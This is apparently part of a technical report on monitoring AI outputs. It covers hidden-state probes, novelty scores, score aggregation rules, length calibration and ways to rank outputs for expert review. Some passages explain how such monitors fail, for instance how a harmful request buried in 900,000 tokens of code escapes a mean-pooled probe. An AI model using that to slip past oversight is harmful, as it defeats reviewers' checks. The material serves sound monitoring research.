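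The probe could also succeed by remembering identifiers. About 94% of the test statements had an exact copy in the training set, and a classifier that used only the text of the identifiers, without hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.983. When Li and colleagues added hidden states from the standalone statements to all the output signals, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, the AUROC rose only from 0.989 to 0.993. Adding the original vectors instead raised it to 0.991. A detector can therefore perform well by itself and still add almost nothing to signals that are easier to obtain. However, an AUROC of 0.989 left little room for improvement, and hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions.

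The task suited standalone statements because whether an identifier exists doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. An identifier that exists but refers to a different weakness from the one in the question counted as correct. To detect that mistake, the statement would have to include the weakness's description. Similarly, "the second factor is positive" in a proof means nothing without the factor's definition and the assumptions in force at that point. A program that rewrites such a claim as a standalone statement can restore too little context and omit the assumption that makes the claim false.

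### When later steps inherit the error

An early mistake can affect many later steps. In the Llama traces that Lu and colleagues studied, 39% of sentences introduced an error, but for 59% of sentences, the reasoning up to that point relied on an error. At least a fifth of the sentences therefore built on an earlier mistake without adding a new one.

These later steps can look stranger than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an agent wrote code that looped over a web search result, although the search function had returned nothing. The code crashed at once, and SOAP's unadjusted score was highest for the error message, one step after the mistake. A reviewer who started there would probably find the cause quickly. In a longer run, though, the highest-scoring step might be the last of many failed retries.

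SOAP corrects for this by passing scores back to earlier steps. The attention from the tokens of step $t$ to those of an earlier step $i$ gives a weight $w_{i,t}$, and the adjusted score is

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose three steps score 1, 3 and 5, the third gives 90% of its attention to the second and 10% to the first, and the second can attend only to the first. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the scores become 2.9, 6 and 5, so the second step overtakes the third. The division has a side effect. If only one later step attends to step $i$, its weight cancels, so even a faint connection passes back the full score. SOAP can limit this by keeping only the strongest connections of each step.

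The adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the CaptainAgent runs from Who&When. A simple penalty for late steps reached only 40.7%, so the attention weights seem to provide useful information there. On the other three sets in the table, the gain was 1.1 to 2.4 points. With a different model on the Magentic-One runs from Who&When, $\gamma$ was tuned to zero, which switched the adjustment off.

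Inherited errors affect the choice of outputs differently. If one mistake makes ten later steps look unusual, the output has eleven high-scoring steps instead of one and is harder to overlook, even if the highest-scoring step isn't the mistake. But this requires visible symptoms like crashes and retries. After a wrong sign in a proof, every later line may follow correctly from the one before, in ordinary notation and algebra, so there may be no high scores to pass back.

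The model may also correct the mistake later, so an output with a high score for one step can still reach the right final answer. Lu and colleagues trained a further probe to estimate whether the reasoning so far rested on an error. In their example traces, its score rose quickly after a wrong sentence and fell only after several correct ones, so it can stay high for a while after the model has fixed the problem.

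### When a step is wrong only beside another

Some errors involve more than one step. A proof may establish on line 4 that $n$ is odd, then divide $n$ by 2 on line 30 as if the result were a whole number. Both lines would be normal in other proofs, and line 30 is wrong only because of line 4. The hidden states for line 30 might reflect the contradiction, since its tokens can attend to line 4, but the novelty score compares them with hidden states for steps from many proofs, including those in which $n$ is even.

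A builder can instead measure how unusual a step is given an earlier one. Suppose that the values of two related steps' vectors along one direction each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and normally have a correlation of 0.95. If the first value is 1.5 and the second is −1.5, neither is unusual alone. But given the first, the second has an expected value of $0.95 \times 1.5 = 1.43$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 0.31$, so it is 9.4 standard deviations below its expected value.

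This requires knowing which steps to compare. An output of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and most are unrelated. Comparing only neighbours would miss a contradiction between lines 4 and 30. Attention weights could select the pairs that are likely to be related, as they do in SOAP, but if the model made the mistake because it ignored line 4, its attention weights on that line may be low.

OAT avoids choosing pairs by predicting each step's vector from the entire run so far. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that it beat random choice on all four sets, by at most 14 points. The test was hard because OAT had learned from successful tool-use runs in a different benchmark, and the test runs may have differed from those runs throughout. A reference set from the same agents and tasks might give better results.

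Relational and inherited errors call for opposite scoring designs. Scoring a step in isolation removes the influence of earlier mistakes, but also the information needed to notice a contradiction. Scoring it in context keeps that information, but may make a correct step look abnormal if it follows a mistake.

### Correct steps that look novel

Averaging over a unit amplifies any difference that its tokens share, whether or not the unit is wrong. Suppose a model abandons an approach halfway through a proof and starts a different one, and this shifts ten tokens by 5 in a common direction. The restart then stands out by 17.7 standard deviations, the same as the error in the example. Scored one at a time, the tokens in both cases would stand out by only 1.8 standard deviations, so using the better unit strengthens the false alarm as much as the correct one.

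This matters more when restarts are common. If 50 outputs in a queue of 1,000 contain a harmless restart and 10 contain an error of the same size, reviewers who read from the top would open about five correct outputs for each wrong one. Restarts are also worth encouraging when the first approach was wrong, and a score that ranks them as suspicious would send reviewers to outputs the model had already corrected.

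A builder can reduce these false alarms by comparing each step with others of the same kind, as with token types. Restarts often begin with recognizable phrases, so a reference set could include a separate group of correct restarts. Labelled restarts would also help. Neither remedy works well for a lemma borrowed from a distant field, because there are no earlier examples to learn from and only someone who understands both fields can tell whether the step is an insight or a mistake.

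## Combining scores with fixed rules, and the effect of length

The simplest aggregation rules for turning token or step scores into one score per output are fixed formulas that need no training.

### What each rule responds to

In the formulas below, $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, $s_{(1)}$ is the highest score in the output, $s_{(2)}$ is the second highest, and $w$ is the length of a window of neighbouring tokens.

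| Rule | Formula | Error pattern it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | A slight drift through the whole output |
| Sum | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | Many small errors whose total matters |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | One isolated spike |
| Top-$k$ average | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}$ | A few scattered spikes |
| Maximum of a moving average | $\max_i \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=0}^{w-1} s_{i+j}$ | A short run of neighbouring high scores |

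How well each rule works depends on the noise in the other scores. Suppose the scores of correct tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each output has 1,000 tokens, and each rule has its own cut-off, set so that the rule flags 5% of correct outputs. The next table gives the share of faulty outputs that each rule catches (the figures for the moving average are approximate).

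| Rule | One token raised by 6 | Ten neighbouring tokens raised by 2 | Every token raised by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7% | 16% | Over 99% |
| Maximum | 98% | 30% | 9% |
| Maximum of a ten-token moving average | 15% | Over 99% | 23% |

The middle column is close to the earlier example of a short wrong equation, where each of ten tokens scored about 1.8 standard deviations above an ordinary one. A run of ten tokens, each raised by 2 standard deviations, stands out by 6.3 standard deviations in a window that covers it exactly, but by only 2 in a window of 100 tokens.

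The top-$k$ average lies between the maximum ($k=1$) and the mean ($k=T$). It suits scattered errors, such as a wrong constant that reappears on several pages. If $k$ is fixed, the average rises with length for the same reason the maximum does. If $k$ is a fixed share of the tokens, longer outputs again dilute a localized error. At 1%, ten wrong tokens can fill the whole top group in a 1,000-token output but only a tenth of it in a 10,000-token output.

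*Softmax* pooling, another compromise, is a weighted average of the token scores in which a token's weight is proportional to $e^{s_t/\phi}$. The result is close to the mean when the temperature $\phi$ is high and close to the maximum when it is low. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists this method alongside the mean, the maximum and the moving average. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that applies softmax weights to the averages of sliding windows instead of taking the highest average.

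Softmax weights can also dilute a spike. Suppose one token scores 6, the others score 0, and $\phi = 1$. The spike has a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$, against 1 for each other token. It gets 89% of the total weight in an output of 50 tokens, 29% in one of 1,000, and less than 0.05% in one of 900,000. For the spike to dominate the average, its $s_t/\phi$ has to exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens, so a temperature that works on short texts may be too high for long ones.

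### What the maximum costs

If a correct token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, and tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of $T$ correct tokens exceeds it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^T$$

The share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm is 4.9% at 50 tokens, 18% at 200 and 63% at 1,000. At 10,000 tokens, almost every correct output triggers one.

Sorting outputs by their maximum token score has the same problem as using a cut-off. If all the tokens in two correct outputs have the same distribution of scores, each token is equally likely to have the highest score. A 1,000-token output therefore has a higher maximum than a 50-token output about 95% of the time (1,000/1,050). A queue sorted this way would be roughly in order of length.

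The mean has the opposite bias. It flags short correct outputs more often, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. With the earlier bell-curve scores, a cut-off of 0.1 flags 24% of correct 50-token outputs but only 0.08% of correct 1,000-token ones. When scores are always positive, such as distances or surprisals, their sum grows roughly in proportion to length.

Some of this dependence on length is legitimate. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 10-step output contains an error 10% of the time and a 200-step output 87% of the time. When each score estimates the probability that a step is wrong, their sum estimates the number of errors and should be higher for long outputs. But novelty scores are not probabilities of error, so the rise in their sum or maximum doesn't match the rise in risk. To account for the higher risk of long outputs, a builder can correct the score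 for length, then add the measured error rate for that length separately.

### Thresholds by length and p-values

One correction is to raise the cut-off for longer outputs. To flag only 5% of correct outputs with the maximum, the builder has to set the cut-off so that about one in 1,000 of their tokens exceeds it at a length of 50, and one in 19,500 at a length of 1,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off rises from 3.1 to 3.9, and to only 5.3 at a million tokens. A token whose score is raised by 6 would still exceed the million-token cut-off three times out of four. The maximum is therefore much less vulnerable to length than the false-alarm figures suggest, provided that the cut-off rises with length.

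Rare names or symbols, however, can give a novelty score a much thicker tail than a bell curve has. If the chance of exceeding a score $u$ is $e^{-u}$, the cut-offs for the same three lengths are 6.9, 9.9 and 16.8. The builder has to measure the tail on correct outputs, because a guess about its shape can matter more than the choice of rule.

The other correction is to convert each output's score into a p-value, the chance that a correct output of the same length would score at least as high. For the maximum, the builder can first find the p-value of the most extreme token, $p_{\min}$, from the scores of correct tokens. If tokens are independent, the p-value of the output is

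$$p_{\text{output}} = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^T$$

A token with a p-value of 0.001 gives a 50-token output a p-value of 0.049 and a 1,000-token output one of 0.63. The program can then sort outputs of all lengths together by their p-values, lowest first.

For any rule, the builder can instead compare the output's score with those of $n$ correct outputs of similar length. If $m$ of them score at least as high, the p-value is $(m+1)/(n+1)$. With 200 correct outputs, the p-value can't fall below 1/201, so several outputs may tie at the top of a long queue, though raw scores could break the ties.

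Both corrections become unreliable when neighbouring scores are correlated. Suppose scores come in blocks of ten identical values, so that 1,000 tokens contain only 100 independent scores. If each score has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is then 9.5%, compared with 63% for 1,000 independent scores. A builder who assumed independence and aimed to flag 5% of correct outputs would set the cut-off too high, flagging only 0.5% of them and missing errors. For the mean, the same assumption makes the cut-off too low. Correlated noise cancels less, so a cut-off meant to flag 5% of correct outputs flags 30%.

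Calibrating on whole outputs accounts for the average correlation between scores, but outputs of the same length can differ in how correlated their scores are. If half of them have independent scores and half have blocks of ten identical scores, a single cut-off for the maximum that flags 5% of all outputs flags about 9% of the first group and 1% of the second. Prose and tables of numbers might differ in this way. The builder would then need separate reference groups for kinds of output as well as for lengths, with fewer examples in each.

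Token scores used to detect machine-written text show evidence of such correlation. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores based on a token's probability or rank differ between two positions in an essay. Adjacent tokens had the most similar scores, and the difference grew with distance. Scores also fluctuated much more at the beginning of a text than later, so a maximum over raw scores may often come from the opening words.

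Wu and colleagues use the first pattern to reduce noise. Their method pulls each token's score towards those of its neighbours and gives the unstable opening tokens less influence. This smoothing should help with a run of wrong tokens, but it would also flatten the score of a single wrong sign between correct symbols. They designed the method to determine the origin of a whole text, and most of the detectors they compare average the token scores.

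### Few strong scores or many weak ones

Statisticians have studied a general version of this problem, in which a small unknown subset of many measurements may have shifted. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse $n$ independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. Correct units have a mean of 0, and wrong ones, if there are any, have a mean of $\mu$. They write the fraction of wrong units as $n^{-\beta}$ and the shift as

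$$\mu = \sqrt{2r\log n}$$

A larger $\beta$ means wrong units are rarer, and a larger $r$ means each one stands out more. With 1,000 units, about 32 are wrong when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 6 when $\beta = 0.75$.

The sum does well when wrong units are common. If there are $m$ of them, they raise it by $m\mu$, while its noise is $\sqrt{n}$. Once $m$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$, the shift disappears in the noise unless $\mu$ is very large. The maximum needs at least one wrong unit to exceed the highest correct one, which lies near $\sqrt{2\log n}$. For large $n$, it succeeds when

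$$r > \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2$$

Donoho and Jin show that no rule can improve on the maximum's limit when $\beta$ is at least 0.75. When $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, detection is possible for any $r$ above $\beta - 0.5$, which is lower than the maximum's limit. Below these limits, the performance of every rule approaches that of a coin toss as $n$ grows.

In that middle range, the wrong units are too few to raise the sum noticeably and too weak to produce the highest score, but they may still produce a surplus of fairly high scores. The statistician John Tukey proposed testing for such a surplus and called the idea *higher criticism*. In his example, a researcher was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

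Donoho and Jin extend his test from 5% to every level. Let $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$ be the sorted p-values of the units. Exactly $i$ of them are at or below $p_{(i)}$, whereas chance would put $np_{(i)}$ there on average. Higher criticism is the largest surplus, measured in standard deviations of the count:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{1 \le i \le n/2} \frac{i - n p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{n p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}}$$

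One simulation tested higher criticism on a million scores, 1,000 of which were shifted by about 2.04. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the maximum would detect the shift in about 43% of cases and the sum in about 65%. But about 23 correct scores and 21 shifted ones should exceed 4.07. The count of correct scores has a standard deviation of 4.8, so the shifted scores add a surplus of about 4.3 standard deviations. The best threshold is about twice the average shift because correct scores are so much rarer there. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2014) repeated the simulation with nearly the same settings and found that the values of higher criticism with and without shifted scores were well separated.

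Donoho and Jin point out that detection close to the limit may require enormous samples. Experts will rarely review outputs with a million independent scores, so the formulas are only a rough guide for an output of 1,000 tokens. By these formulas, the maximum suits an output of that length with up to about 6 strange tokens, and the sum suits one with well over 32. For 100 steps, the corresponding numbers are 3 and 10. The maximum is therefore the right choice for a single wrong step, while higher criticism may work better for a mistake that makes several later steps look slightly odd.

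The limits apply when the wrong units are scattered at unknown positions. Ten scattered tokens among 1,000, each shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, are just below the limit. If the ten tokens are adjacent, a ten-token moving average raises the shift to 4.7 standard deviations, while the highest average in a correct output exceeds about 3.7 only 5% of the time. The claim that no rule can succeed therefore applies only to rules that ignore the positions of the scores, and most localized errors occupy neighbouring tokens.

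In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010) found a similar division when scores can shift in either direction and their squares are summed. To detect a single shifted score among $n$, the sum of squares needs a shift of about $n^{1/4}$, while the maximum needs about $\sqrt{2\log n}$. These shifts are 5.6 and 3.7 for 1,000 scores, and 32 and 5.3 for a million.

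### Using higher criticism on text

The original form of higher criticism is unstable because the smallest p-value can dominate it. If the smallest of 1,000 p-values is 0.00001, the first term is 9.9, and a value that low or lower occurs by chance in 1% of correct outputs. In simulations with 1,000 scores, Donoho and Jin needed a cut-off of 10.1 to keep false positives at 1%. Ignoring p-values below $1/n$ reduced the cut-off to 3.95. This helps when the evidence consists of many moderately high scores, but it discards the p-value that a single extreme error would produce.

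Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, applied the idea to articles by a language model in which someone had replaced or added a few sentences. They scored each sentence by its average surprisal under a second language model, then converted the score to a p-value by comparing it with the scores of machine-written sentences of the same length. If the lengths were not matched, short sentences would look suspicious because the first words of a sentence are harder to predict. They left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the score was ineffective on them.

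One test used GPT-3.5 articles, averaging 180 sentences, with sentences from Wikipedia planted in them. Higher criticism was more accurate than the smallest p-value alone in every configuration. It also did much better than a classifier trained on one embedding per article, which fits the case against pooling first. However, the two methods differed in the information they used as well as in their order of operations. Higher criticism used surprisal, which is sensitive to who wrote a sentence, whereas the embedding may mostly reflect subject matter.

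The result has little bearing on a single wrong sentence. Kashtan and Kipnis use a version of the formula with $i/n$ in place of $p_{(i)}$ in the denominator, so one sentence alone can bring the statistic to at most about 1, however strange it is. In an article of 60 sentences, four with p-values of zero would bring it to 2.07. The 5% cut-off for that length is about 2.1, so it usually takes about five strange sentences for the test to flag the article.

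Their comparison also put the smallest-p-value rule at a disadvantage, because most sentence lengths had only around 100 reference sentences and so no p-value could be much below 0.01. With 60 sentences, the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for taking the minimum, raises 0.01 to 0.6, so even the lowest possible p-value would not be significant. A rule based on the most extreme score needs a much larger reference set than one based on a surplus of moderately high scores.

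In a smaller test, a person edited 18 machine-written biographies, changing between 10% and 29% of the sentences. With the better of two scoring models, higher criticism flagged 12 of the edited versions and 3 of the originals at the 5% level. About one false alarm would be expected at that level, but 18 articles are too few to be sure that the p-values were wrong. The p-values assumed that sentences were independent. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the cut-off using complete unedited documents, where enough are available, because this accounts for the dependence between sentences.

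Higher criticism tolerates short-range dependence fairly well but can fail under strong correlation. Donoho and Jin describe a remedy, which is to transform the scores first to remove the correlation. For a sequence, this can mean subtracting from each score the value predicted from the previous one. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the remainder has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so a single token raised by 2 stands out by 4.6 standard deviations instead of 2. In a run of ten raised tokens, only the first stands out that much. Each of the others exceeds its predicted value by just 0.2, or 0.46 standard deviations, because the raised score before it also raises the prediction.

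### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

The clearest comparison of aggregation rules on long texts used trained probes on inputs rather than novelty scores on outputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and short conversations. The long test prompts combined a request with large amounts of public code. The benign ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones were built in a similar way, with the request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

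| Rule | Long harmful prompts missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| Maximum of an exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention-weighted average, with long training prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

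The mean probe detected most short attacks, so it can detect harmful requests. It fails on long attacks because a 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt has a weight of only about 0.1% in the mean, and the surrounding code determines the rest. The exponential moving average uses a probe trained the same way. At each token, it adds half the new score to half the previous average, and the final score is the highest average reached. Changing only how the scores are combined cut misses from 99.1% to 1.7% but raised false positives from 0.5% to 13.6%.

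That average gives most of its weight to the last two or three tokens, so it smooths out less noise than a ten-token window. The window rule in the table computes an attention-weighted average inside each window and takes the highest result. It flagged far fewer benign prompts than the maximum over single tokens and missed slightly more attacks. We would expect this if harmful requests produce runs of high scores and ordinary code produces isolated spikes. The probes also compute token scores differently, so the window may not account for the whole difference.

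If tokens were independent, one false alarm in about 1.6 million tokens would be enough to produce the 44% false-positive rate for the single-token maximum. The benign requests came from a collection of short prompts on which the same probe had a false-positive rate of 1.9%, so the added code caused nearly all of the increase. Other probes that took a maximum over single tokens flagged from 1.9% to 82.1% of the long benign prompts. The maximum depends on the highest scores a probe gives to harmless tokens, and these can differ greatly between probes that perform about equally well on short text.

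These percentages reflect both lost signal and poorly calibrated cut-offs. Kramár and colleagues chose each cut-off on short validation prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and applied it unchanged to the long prompts. The attention probe flagged none of the long benign prompts, so a lower cut-off might have caught more attacks with few added false alarms. A higher cut-off for the single-token maximum might similarly have removed many of its false alarms. AUROCs for the long prompts alone would measure how well each rule ranks them, but the reported error rates come from one cut-off per probe. The error bars are also wide, and several of the best probes can't be reliably ranked against each other.

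Including long prompts in training solved most of the attention probe's problem, but at 22 times the training cost. A novelty score doesn't need this training, but its cut-off still has to be set using correct outputs of similar length to those in the queue. Long outputs take experts the most time to verify, so a builder is likely to have the fewest reference examples at the lengths where calibration matters most.

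## Deciding which outputs an expert should read

A detector with a high AUROC can still send experts mostly correct outputs. Suppose 1% of 100,000 outputs contain a localized error, and a detector flags 80% of the 1,000 bad outputs and 5% of the 99,000 good ones. It then flags 800 bad outputs and 4,950 good ones, so only 14% of the flagged outputs are bad. If experts can read 500 outputs, a random sample of the flagged ones would contain about 70 bad outputs, compared with about 5 in a random sample of all 100,000.

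### The order at the top

An expert should find more errors by reading the highest-scoring outputs first than by picking flagged outputs at random. If the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with these rates has an AUROC of 0.961, and its 500 highest-scoring outputs contain about 330 errors.

Now suppose that 500 of the good outputs use correct but unusual methods and score above everything else. The AUROC falls only to 0.956, because it averages over all pairs of good and bad outputs, and these 500 appear in 0.5% of the pairs. But the experts would read those 500 and find no errors. Novelty scores are particularly prone to this, because an unusual method gets a high score even when it is correct.

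A builder with a fixed review budget should measure how many errors reviewers would reach within it. A second useful measure, from code review, is the number of clean lines a developer reads before reaching the first faulty one. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020) uses this measure because developers may stop following a ranking that starts with false alarms.

The gap between AUROC and performance at the top of the ranking also appears in real detectors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, but the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example queue, a detector with those rates would flag 1,420 outputs, still nearly three times the budget, and 430 of them would contain errors.

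In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained mean-pooled probes to detect wrong answers to numerical questions about company filings, with answers of at most 400 tokens. Reviewers who read the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would see 45% of the errors. They would see 37% if the 20% were chosen by the model's own judgement of whether each answer was true, and 20% if they were chosen at random. Mean pooling can therefore produce a useful review queue when answers are short and the probe is trained on labelled errors.

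But errors were common in that test. Qwen3-8B got 30% of the questions wrong, so about two-thirds of the answers in the reviewed 20% were wrong. In a queue where only 1% of answers are wrong, about 5% of the flagged answers would be wrong, assuming the same cut-off and the same rates of missed errors and false alarms.

### Thresholds, rankings and quotas

A fixed threshold lets a program decide whether to flag each output as soon as it arrives, but it makes the experts' workload unpredictable. If a new model writes in an unfamiliar style, the number of flags could jump from 5,750 to 20,000 without any rise in errors.

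Taking the 500 highest-scoring outputs always fits the budget, but ranking requires a complete batch. The cut-off is also relative, so experts read 500 outputs whether the batch contains 5,000 errors or none. When all outputs share a single ranking, one kind can fill the top places. For example, if every program that uses an unfamiliar library scores high, those programs may take all 500 places, and experts would read no proofs.

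Quotas prevent this by reserving places for each task or range of lengths, so that outputs are ranked only against others of their kind. They also limit the damage when a correction for length is imperfect. But equal quotas waste reading time if errors are concentrated in one group. It is better to move places between groups until the last output read in each has about the same chance of being wrong. Quotas also become useless if the groups are too narrow. With 50 tasks and five length ranges, for example, 500 places would give each group only two.

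None of these policies considers how long an output takes to read. Suppose an expert has one hour and five outputs to choose from:

| Output | Chance of an error | Reading time in minutes | Expected bad outputs found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 60% | 60 | 0.010 |
| Program A | 30% | 20 | 0.015 |
| Program B | 24% | 20 | 0.012 |
| Answer A | 10% | 5 | 0.020 |
| Answer B | 8% | 5 | 0.016 |

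Ranking by the chance of an error selects the proof, and the expert finds an expected 0.60 bad outputs. Ranking by the last column selects the other four outputs, and the expert finds an expected 0.72 with ten minutes left over. These figures are correct only if the expert always recognizes an error. They also require real probabilities, so the builder has to use past reviews to find out how often outputs with a given novelty score were wrong.

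Ranking by the rate isn't always optimal. If the proof had an 85% chance of being wrong, its rate would be 0.014, still below the rates of Program A and both answers. The rule would pick those three first, leaving too little of the hour for the proof, even though reading only the proof would be the best choice. This is a knapsack problem, in which items of different sizes and values must fit into a limited space. With hundreds of hours available, ranking by the rate loses less than the value of one output, so the loss rarely matters.

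Errors also differ in how much finding them is worth. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

$$\text{review value} = \frac{\text{risk} \times \text{repairability} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost}}$$

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors. Two queues of 144 answers, one ranked by risk alone and the other by estimated review value, consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. But only about 43 of the errors in the first queue could be corrected mechanically from the evidence, compared with 102 in the second.

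Despite that gain, the second queue left more harm unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity. In the run they break down by error type, it skipped all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because their formula rated such errors as hard to repair. They set the weights for repairability and impact by hand and assumed every review took the same time, so the experiment is weak evidence about reading time. A team that needs to know whether a proof is valid would probably drop repairability from the formula, because an error that nobody can fix matters at least as much as one that is easy to fix.

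### Length as a cost

Longer outputs contain more errors and take longer to read. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes a minute to read, a 10-step output has 0.1 errors on average and a 200-step output has 2. Both have 0.01 errors per minute of reading, so length doesn't affect which one an expert should read.

The result changes if the goal is to find bad outputs and experts always read to the end. The short output then yields 0.0096 bad outputs per minute and the long one 0.0043, because a second error in the same output doesn't add to the count. If experts stop at the first error, both again yield 0.01. Preparation time favors the long output. If experts need 20 minutes to understand the problem before reading each output, the long one yields 0.0091 errors per minute and the short one 0.0033.

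If each token's score estimates the chance of an error there, a builder who wants the most errors per output would rank outputs by the sum of their token scores. One who wants the most errors per minute of reading would rank them by the mean if reading time is proportional to length, because the sum divided by reading time is then proportional to the mean.

Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, compared these rules for a related decision, which texts a person should label to train a tagger (a small statistical model that marks items such as names in a text). They measured the tagger's entropy at each token and either averaged or summed it over the text. Then they chose the highest-scoring texts, retrained the tagger on the new labels, and repeated this until it had received 150 texts. The table gives the area under the tagger's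 accuracy (F1) curve, which has a maximum of 150.

| Selection rule | Average of eight collections | News articles | Email signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.1 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Longest first | 83.9 | 79.4 | 82.7 |
| Average token entropy | 78.0 | 38.9 | 89.3 |
| Summed token entropy | 90.7 | 89.7 | 88.3 |

Choosing texts by their averaged scores did worse than choosing at random overall, and far worse on news articles. Settles and Craven found that averaged scores sometimes favoured short texts with few or no names to label. Taking the longest texts first was barely better than random, so the tendency of summed scores to select long texts doesn't fully explain their advantage.

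However, their budget limited the number of texts, not the time spent labelling them. Labelling 150 long texts probably takes longer than labelling 150 short ones, so the experiment doesn't show which rule is better per hour. They note that the relationship between length and labelling time is not simple. Their goal was also to train a tagger rather than to find errors. Their best rule on average, at 92.2, favoured uncertain texts that resembled many others, because the tagger learns more from typical examples. A novelty score would rank those texts lower.

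Software engineers face the same trade-off when they choose which files to inspect for bugs. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (2024) describes methods that rank files by predicted defects per line of code. One of them reportedly found 35% of the defects with 20% of the reading effort. Such rankings can favour many short files over a few long ones, and a line count doesn't include the time it takes to open and understand each file. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) therefore also counts how many files developers must open for the same number of lines. In its hypothetical example, they open 600 files to find 10 defective ones.

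Ranking outputs by errors per minute can also leave the longest ones permanently unread. If a long output is important, such as a proof that other work depends on, the builder can assign it a higher impact or reserve a quota for such outputs.

### Limiting the share of false flags

Some teams can vary how much they read but want to keep wasted effort below a limit, for instance by allowing no more than 20% of the flagged outputs to be false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to do this with a reference set. They convert each new output's score into a conformal p-value, which is the same $(m+1)/(n+1)$ as in the correction for length, where $m$ of the $n$ reference outputs score at least as high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all $N$ outputs in the queue and finds the largest $k$ for which

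$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{N}$$

It flags the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values. Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share of false flags. Flagging every output with a p-value below $t$ would produce at most $Nt$ false flags on average. Setting $t = \alpha k/N$ makes this limit $\alpha k$, which is a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ flagged outputs.

All the p-values depend on the same reference set, so they aren't independent. If the reference set happens to contain unusually few extreme outputs, every new output looks more extreme. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds under this kind of dependence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values tend to rise and fall together, and that the procedure is known to work when they do. The dependence does invalidate other methods, such as Fisher's test, which combines p-values to test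 whether a batch contains any outliers. Its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5% if a large batch is three times the size of the reference set.

With the bell-curve detector from the example and a very large reference set, a limit of 20% would flag about 270 outputs, of which 217 contain errors. If the experts have already set aside time for 500, stopping at 270 would miss about 113 more errors in the next 230 outputs. The procedure suits teams that pay for each review, while a team with a fixed budget can read from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out.

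The procedure also needs far more reference outputs than many teams have. With $n$ reference outputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. Flagging 270 of 100,000 outputs at a limit of 20% requires p-values of 0.00054 or less, and therefore at least 1,851 reference outputs. With only 200, at least 2,488 outputs would have to tie at the smallest p-value before the procedure flagged any. Even if all 1,000 errors had that p-value, only about 500 good outputs would share it on average, for a total of about 1,500, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar failure with machine labels for administrative texts. A weighted version of the method, calibrated on 53 examples, accepted no labels at limits of 10% or lower and became useful only at 20%.

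The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the reference set:

- Its outputs must come from the same distribution as the good outputs in the queue. If last year's model wrote the reference set, correct outputs from this year's model may all look new, and false flags can exceed the limit.
- It must be free of errors. Suppose nobody checked it and 1% of its outputs contain errors, as in the queue. Those errors score as high as the ones in the queue, so the 270th output in the example gets a p-value near 0.0027 instead of 0.00054, and the procedure usually flags nothing.
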